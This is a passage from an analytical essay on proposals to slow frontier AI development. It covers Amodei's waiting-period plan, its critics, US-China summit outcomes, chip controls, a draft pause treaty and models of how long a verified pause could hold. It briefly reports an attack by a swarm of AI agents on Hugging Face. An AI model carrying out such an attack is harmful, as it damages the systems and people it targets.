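2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models.
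3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company must wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. The government paces the frontier by holding back models that pass certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match.

The government could block internal use and training as well as sales. This closes a gap in Amodei's earlier proposal, which was modelled on aircraft certification and would have let a company use a model that failed its tests to build a better one.

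The fourth element is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It sets a waiting period before a model can help to design the next one, so that people have time to study it. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to write routine code, so a complete ban on using AI to develop AI would be impractical. With no limit, however, a model could build its successor, which could then build its own, without any human understanding what changed.

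Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they follow the federal rules. The liability position partly answers Sacks, who had suggested that the companies wanted to slow down because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to enormous claims.

Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version of the waiting period. It also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said no security incident prompted the delay.

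### Why companies do not slow down alone

Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can slow down by itself, and roughly how long a delay one has been willing to accept. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in six weeks if its rivals kept their pace.

The money at stake has grown quickly. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing to sell shares. Investors who buy on that basis expect the company to keep releasing better models, and customers can switch suppliers if it does not.

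Borrowing adds to the pressure because lenders want repayment on schedule, whatever the pace of research. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the largest cloud companies, which supply much of the computing power for AI, were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. A long slowdown could leave these companies with expensive data centres and less income than planned, which gives them a reason to resist one even if their executives fear the technology.

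Anthropic went public less than two weeks before the second essay. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that the shares had sold at $83 and had briefly fallen below that price, but rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 on the morning the essay appeared. Investors evidently did not panic over a six-week delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, and they might react very differently to a year's delay. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against profit, which gives it more freedom than most listed companies have.

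Amodei's alternative to slowing down alone is a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. This could plausibly spread cheap improvements, but it is much less likely to spread a long delay, because a company that copied one would lose more in sales than it gained in recruits.

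The strategy also works best for the leading company, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead on safety, which encourages others to race too. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

### How much time the measures would buy

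The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median delay to AI that fully automates AI research and to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
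|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The law Amodei describes would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so companies might avoid some of the delay by improving their models in small steps. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has so far adopted it as an experiment. All the estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

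The first milestone is delayed by about the length of the wait, and the second by nearly twice as much. One would expect this if each generation of AI helps build the next, because a late start in one round also delays the later ones.

Postponing one training run by six weeks does far less. In the model, it delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during the wait and use what they find when the run starts. A company that wants to slow frontier AI progress therefore has to slow its research as well as its training.

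These delays are short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. If the proportions in the table held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of about a year for the first milestone and about seven months for the second. His proposal would let a regulator lengthen the wait substantially, so the law could in principle gain that much time, but a wait of 60 to 90 days would not.

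Short delays also do less harm. Even if every later cure arrived two months late, the loss would be a sixth of that from a year's delay.

### The objections

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, worries more about whose models the world uses than about hospitals or research. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it if a danger emerges. Leavy thinks inspections and recall powers would discourage American companies from releasing such models. China already leads in these models, and people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

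That is a real commercial cost, but China won this lead while American companies were going as fast as they could, so a slowdown cannot have caused it. Congress could also regulate weaker open models less strictly than frontier ones. A harder objection to answer is that a long American slowdown would let Chinese companies catch up at the frontier. Amodei replies that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on chip exports. He may be right about a delay of a few months, but his reply gives little reason to think the same of a delay of several years.

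The writer Venkatesh Rao argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that slower, smoother progress ends up being faster. Waymo, which expanded cautiously and outlasted Cruise, fits this idea. But Cruise failed because a regulator suspended it after a crash, and nobody could similarly suspend a Chinese laboratory to help a more careful American competitor.

Others suspect a commercial motive. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the call may be sincere but adds that the leading companies could use the time to deal with imbalances that rapid model progress has created. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but notes that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would be ahead when the slowdown began and already follows many of the practices it wants to make compulsory. Such a motive doesn't make the danger less real, but it is a good reason for someone other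 than Anthropic to write the rules.

Karpf's most useful criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but the government requires banks to admit those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. If Anthropic invites an evaluator in, it can also ask them to leave. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so Karpf expects lower-paid evaluators to apply for them eventually. Evaluators with matching salaries would probably depend on the industry for the money. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

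The law Amodei proposed in November would fix part of this by requiring evaluators and giving the government power to act on their findings. It would not settle who pays the evaluators or where they work next. Congress could fund them through a levy on all frontier companies and bar them from joining a company they had recently inspected.

Lifland, in contrast to Leavy, argues that the plan is too weak. He supports the risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, but believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States seeks an international agreement. He also prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may spend on AI research to rules that depend on whether safety has kept up with capability. Inspectors can check whether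 a company has exceeded a cap, whereas companies with billions of dollars at stake would contest a judgement about whether a model is safe enough.

Lifland and Leavy are both right that America's lead limits how long it can slow down alone. Leavy sees this as a reason not to start slowing down, while Lifland sees it as a reason to negotiate with China quickly.

### What the public wants

Polls suggest that Americans are more willing to slow down than their government is. In a survey that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent of adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, and 5 per cent favoured the fast, lightly regulated development then under way. The institute campaigns for a ban, which may have influenced its choice of questions. But in a survey that Gallup ran with the think tank SCSP that year, 80 per cent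 wanted rules on AI safety and data security even if these slowed development.

Both surveys predate the companies' proposal, and neither result shows how many people would still choose the slower course if China did not follow. In September, Garekar reported that public opinion on AI and data centres was souring and that members of Congress were under growing pressure to act before the midterm elections. The new House, which has a Democratic majority, will meet in January, about when Anthropic is due to start its postponed training run.

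## Talks between the United States and China on AI limits

Most objections to an American slowdown assume that China would not join one. Donald Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither has publicly offered to develop AI more slowly.

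### The September summit

Hours before the Washington talks on 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026). Xi then said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times took this as a sign of some openness to limits (*‘Under human control’*, 2026). Trump probably overstated how far the two countries agreed, although Xi did not name any limit he would accept.

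The two governments announced the results of their talks on 26 September. A White House fact sheet, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists the same two items. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and describes the summit as producing no major breakthroughs.

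An incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face in July hit a Chinese bank, Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack by the American government. A direct line would let American officials explain quickly. Neither country has to slow its companies or admit inspectors to set up a channel, which is probably why the two sides could agree on one.

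### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November. Most of what is known about the AI results comes from what American officials said on television afterwards. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

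The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither result.

| Reported outcome | Who reported it | In the Chinese account? |
|---|---|---|
| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump | No |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Bessent | No |
| Coordination against AI risks, and human control of AI | Xinhua | Yes, as Xi's proposal |
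| Cooperation on "super intelligence" | Xinhua | Yes, as Trump's proposal |

China may have agreed to the first two without publicising them, but a promise that only one side has announced is easy for the other to disown. Bessent also described the military promise inconsistently, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then speaking only of "major" operations. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the promise will work. Even a clear promise would restrict how armies use AI, not how capable the models become.

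The two official English versions of Xi's own proposal also differ. He wants the countries to guard against what Xinhua's website translates as the "security risks" of AI, and Xinhua's text on the Chinese government's website translates as "safety risks". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. An American official might take "security" to mean hackers and spies, and "safety" to mean a model that its developers cannot control, so the two governments could endorse the same sentence with different dangers in mind.

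On the same day, Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific leaders' summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements to manage. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for coordination. Trump can consistently oppose global regulation and support guardrails if the guardrails he has in mind are a private arrangement between two countries that does not affect the pace of development.

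### Whether either side has offered to slow down

The official statements contain no such offer. The White House fact sheet covers talks and incidents. Bessent said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi has gone further than Trump in calling for common rules. At a conference in Shanghai in July, he asked for shared governance rules and technical standards. But standards can apply however fast models improve, and every leading AI company also says it wants humans to stay in control. Xi has not named a level of capability at which China would stop, or said it would admit inspectors.

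Either government can make these statements without giving anything up, so they are poor evidence of whether it would stop if the other did. An offer of something it would be reluctant to give, such as access to its data centres, would be better evidence. A meeting in Shenzhen between Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, produced a joint declaration but no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

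### How a slowdown looks from Beijing

When American company heads called for a slowdown in September, Beijing described the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's article *Pacing the Frontier*. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI.

Chinese officials had reasons for this suspicion. Amodei warned in his essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he made coordination with authoritarian countries the last step of his plan. He also counts on chip controls to hold China back. If China accepted such a plan, it might expect to remain behind the United States.

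Slowing American companies first would be an odd way to contain China. Trump and other Americans oppose the proposal because they think it would help China catch up. Each side therefore suspects that the same slowdown would benefit the other. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) likewise describes two countries that each see the other as the problem.

### Chip controls

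On 16 November, just before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department announced new restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. Earlier controls had focused mainly on chips that entered China.

The Business Times reported that China was already complaining in September that American controls constrained its companies. The new rule also limits what those companies can rent abroad. To China, which is behind, the United States seems to be forcing its rival to slow down while refusing to do so itself.

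Bessent described the existing controls differently. He said that Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, had received few Chinese orders because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Chinese companies may therefore lack good chips partly because of their own government's policy.

The US chip controls have mixed effects on the chances of an agreement. They lengthen the time China would need to catch up, so the United States could pause with less fear of losing its lead. The United States could also offer more chips in return for inspections. But if the controls push Chinese companies out of foreign data centres and towards Chinese-made chips, outsiders will find it harder to count their computing power, because a chip rented in Malaysia is much easier for the United States to track than one made and installed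 in China.

### The treaty proposed in November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty to halt advances in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming more capable until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

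The main limits apply to the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

| Computation used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> operations | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned |

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, four times the treaty's upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. Because better methods let developers get more from the same computation, the treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide.

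Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would mean forgoing some beneficial AI, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors and imposing losses on industry and investors. They accept these drawbacks because many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the chance is a hundred times smaller would probably decide that a halt of several decades isn't worth these drawbacks. Scher and colleagues also concede that governments lack the political will to adopt the treaty now.

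### Where other countries come in

A deal between the United States and China alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer elsewhere would probably take a couple of years. They expect most countries to join a coalition led by the two strongest AI powers in return for security and access to AI infrastructure. Under their proposal, the coalition would sanction countries that refuse and, as a last resort, disrupt projects to build superintelligence.

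This arrangement gives other countries obligations but little say. The council governing the treaty would at first include only the United States and China, although it could admit others. A small council makes it easier to change the limits quickly. But a country such as India would have no vote, even though it would bear the full harm of an AI catastrophe and the full delay in any cures. Global rules, which Xi prefers, are more attractive to such countries than a private understanding between two presidents.

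Some countries have more influence than their own AI companies would suggest. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Netherlands, so neither the United States nor China could track new chips well without Taiwanese and Dutch help. Countries that host data centres for foreign customers would also have to admit inspectors.

### How inspectors would check compliance

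To verify an agreement, each country would first declare how many AI chips it has and where they are, and the other would check this against sales records, electricity use, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblower reports. This is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that come from a few manufacturers. New chips are easier to track than old ones because inspectors can record them as they leave the factory. The main gap is the chips that companies have already bought, some through smugglers.

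Small groups of chips are another gap. The treaty would ban groups with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. If each chip performs 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about half its rated speed, 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the treaty's lower limit of 10<sup>22</sup> operations and almost four years to reach the upper limit. A single hidden group therefore poses little threat. A hundred groups, worth about $50 million, could reach the upper limit in two weeks if they could train one model together without losing speed. Slow connections between sites make that difficult today, but the treaty would become harder to enforce if researchers solved the problem.

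Next, inspectors would visit the large data centres. Scher and colleagues propose giving them continuous physical access at first. Inspectors could count the chips and check that nobody had moved them, but they could not tell what the chips were computing. Visits may also reveal too much about everything else in the building, which is one reason Chatham House doubts that China would agree to them. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue more generally that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security.

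In the last step, inspectors would try to tell whether a data centre's chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers, which is called inference. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to report this, so that inspectors would need to see less, but these mechanisms still have to be developed. The distinction is also becoming harder to draw, because companies now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems, which uses the chips in much the same way as inference.

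Counting chips cannot reveal a better training method that a few researchers worked out on a whiteboard. To detect such methods, the treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers, and these would be least reliable in a country that punishes people for talking to foreigners.

### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Even perfect knowledge of a breach is useful only if there is time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how that time changes while both countries are keeping to a pause. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through knowledge that spreads from the leader, called diffusion.

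If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag. At first, the follower gets about 81.5 per cent of its speed from diffusion, or learning from the leader, and the rest from its own research. Diffusion weakens as the gap closes because there is less left to learn.

Now suppose that both stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so that computing power doubles every six months. In Gan's model a country needs four times the computing power to double the pace of its research. After two years the follower has 16 times as much computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. Diffusion is no faster than before. If the follower broke the agreement then, its initial speed compared with a breach on the first day would be

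81.5 + (4 × 18.5) = 155.5, against 100

The advantage grows as the follower gets closer, because diffusion weakens and the follower relies more on its own research. The follower would catch up in 5.74 months instead of 12, so the leader would have less than half the time to discover the breach and restart its own work, even though the gap between the two countries has not changed.

A shorter response time requires more monitoring, which costs money. Gan finds that an agreement can last only if the necessary monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In the main example, the cost exceeds this limit when the response time falls below 6.89 months.

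| Assumptions | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

All these periods are much shorter than the proposed pauses. Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, has the two countries pause from 2035 to 2040. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues could last for decades.

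The exact months mean little, because Gan chose the inputs to illustrate the argument. The main example assumes that the time available to answer a breach by the leader stays at 12 months, and a shorter time would end the agreement sooner. The model also counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk of letting inspectors in, which is probably what worries governments most. The general result, that either side can restart faster than before if chips accumulate during a pause, does not depend on those numbers.

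If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The United States therefore has a reason to keep its chip controls during an agreement, and China has an equally good reason to refuse an agreement that keeps them.

Gan also finds that if the follower keeps racing, making the leader wait before it uses new models for research lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world. Most of the delay comes late in development, when models are most dangerous and the follower has time to catch up. This is a serious objection to the waiting period in Amodei's November proposal unless China adopts one too, though it rests on the same illustrative numbers.

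### Hospitals, cars and exemptions

The simplest way to stop Gan's clock would be to limit the number of chips. If computing power did not grow during the pause, a breach in the third year would be no faster than one on the first day. But hospitals, drug companies and robotaxi companies use many of the same chips as frontier laboratories, so a limit would also restrict deployment of AI that already works.

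A pause without such a limit could help deployment. In Gan's baseline, a frontier company spends 50 per cent of its computing power on making models more capable, 5 per cent on safety and 45 per cent on serving customers. If it stopped making models more capable and gave that computing power to customers, they would have more than twice as much. Clinics might then get today's models more cheaply, but patients would wait longer for any cures that depend on better ones.

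The same chips would be the means of breaking the agreement, however. Suppose customers use 95 per cent of a leading country's computing power during the pause, and its government secretly diverts a tenth of that to frontier research. Research would then have 9.5 per cent of the total instead of the usual 50. Since the pace of research in Gan's model rises with the square root of the computing power, it would be

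√(9.5 / 50) ≈ 0.44

or 44 per cent of full speed. Diverting just one per cent of the customers' share would still give about 14 per cent of full speed. An exemption for useful services would therefore need close checking, because a small leak could support a substantial research programme.

Scher and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by limiting the scale of training regardless of its purpose. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was really for medicine if its training was below the limit. Specialised models that read mammograms are probably well below it, but biology models can exceed it. The American company EvolutionaryScale reported using about 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, which is just over the limit. Banning such models would delay drug research for little gain in safety, unless the model could also help someone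 design a biological weapon. Exempting them would require inspectors to confirm that the company was training only on proteins.

Driving systems raise a similar problem. The computers inside robotaxis are scattered and poorly connected, so they would be of little use for training a frontier model. But the data centres where companies train and test their driving software hold many powerful chips in one place, so inspectors would have to monitor them and would sometimes need to see the data as well. The United States has banned Chinese driving software from its roads, and is unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into data centres that store video of American streets. Hospitals would likewise object to inspectors seeing their patients' data.

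The hardest uses to exempt would be those that rely on general models. A scientist might ask a model to plan experiments on a cancer drug while an engineer asks the same model, running in the same data centre, to plan experiments on a better AI. Neither request involves training a model, and both require the same kind of computation. An inspector could tell them apart only by reading them, but a drug company would want to keep its requests secret from competitors, and its government would want to keep them from a foreign rival.
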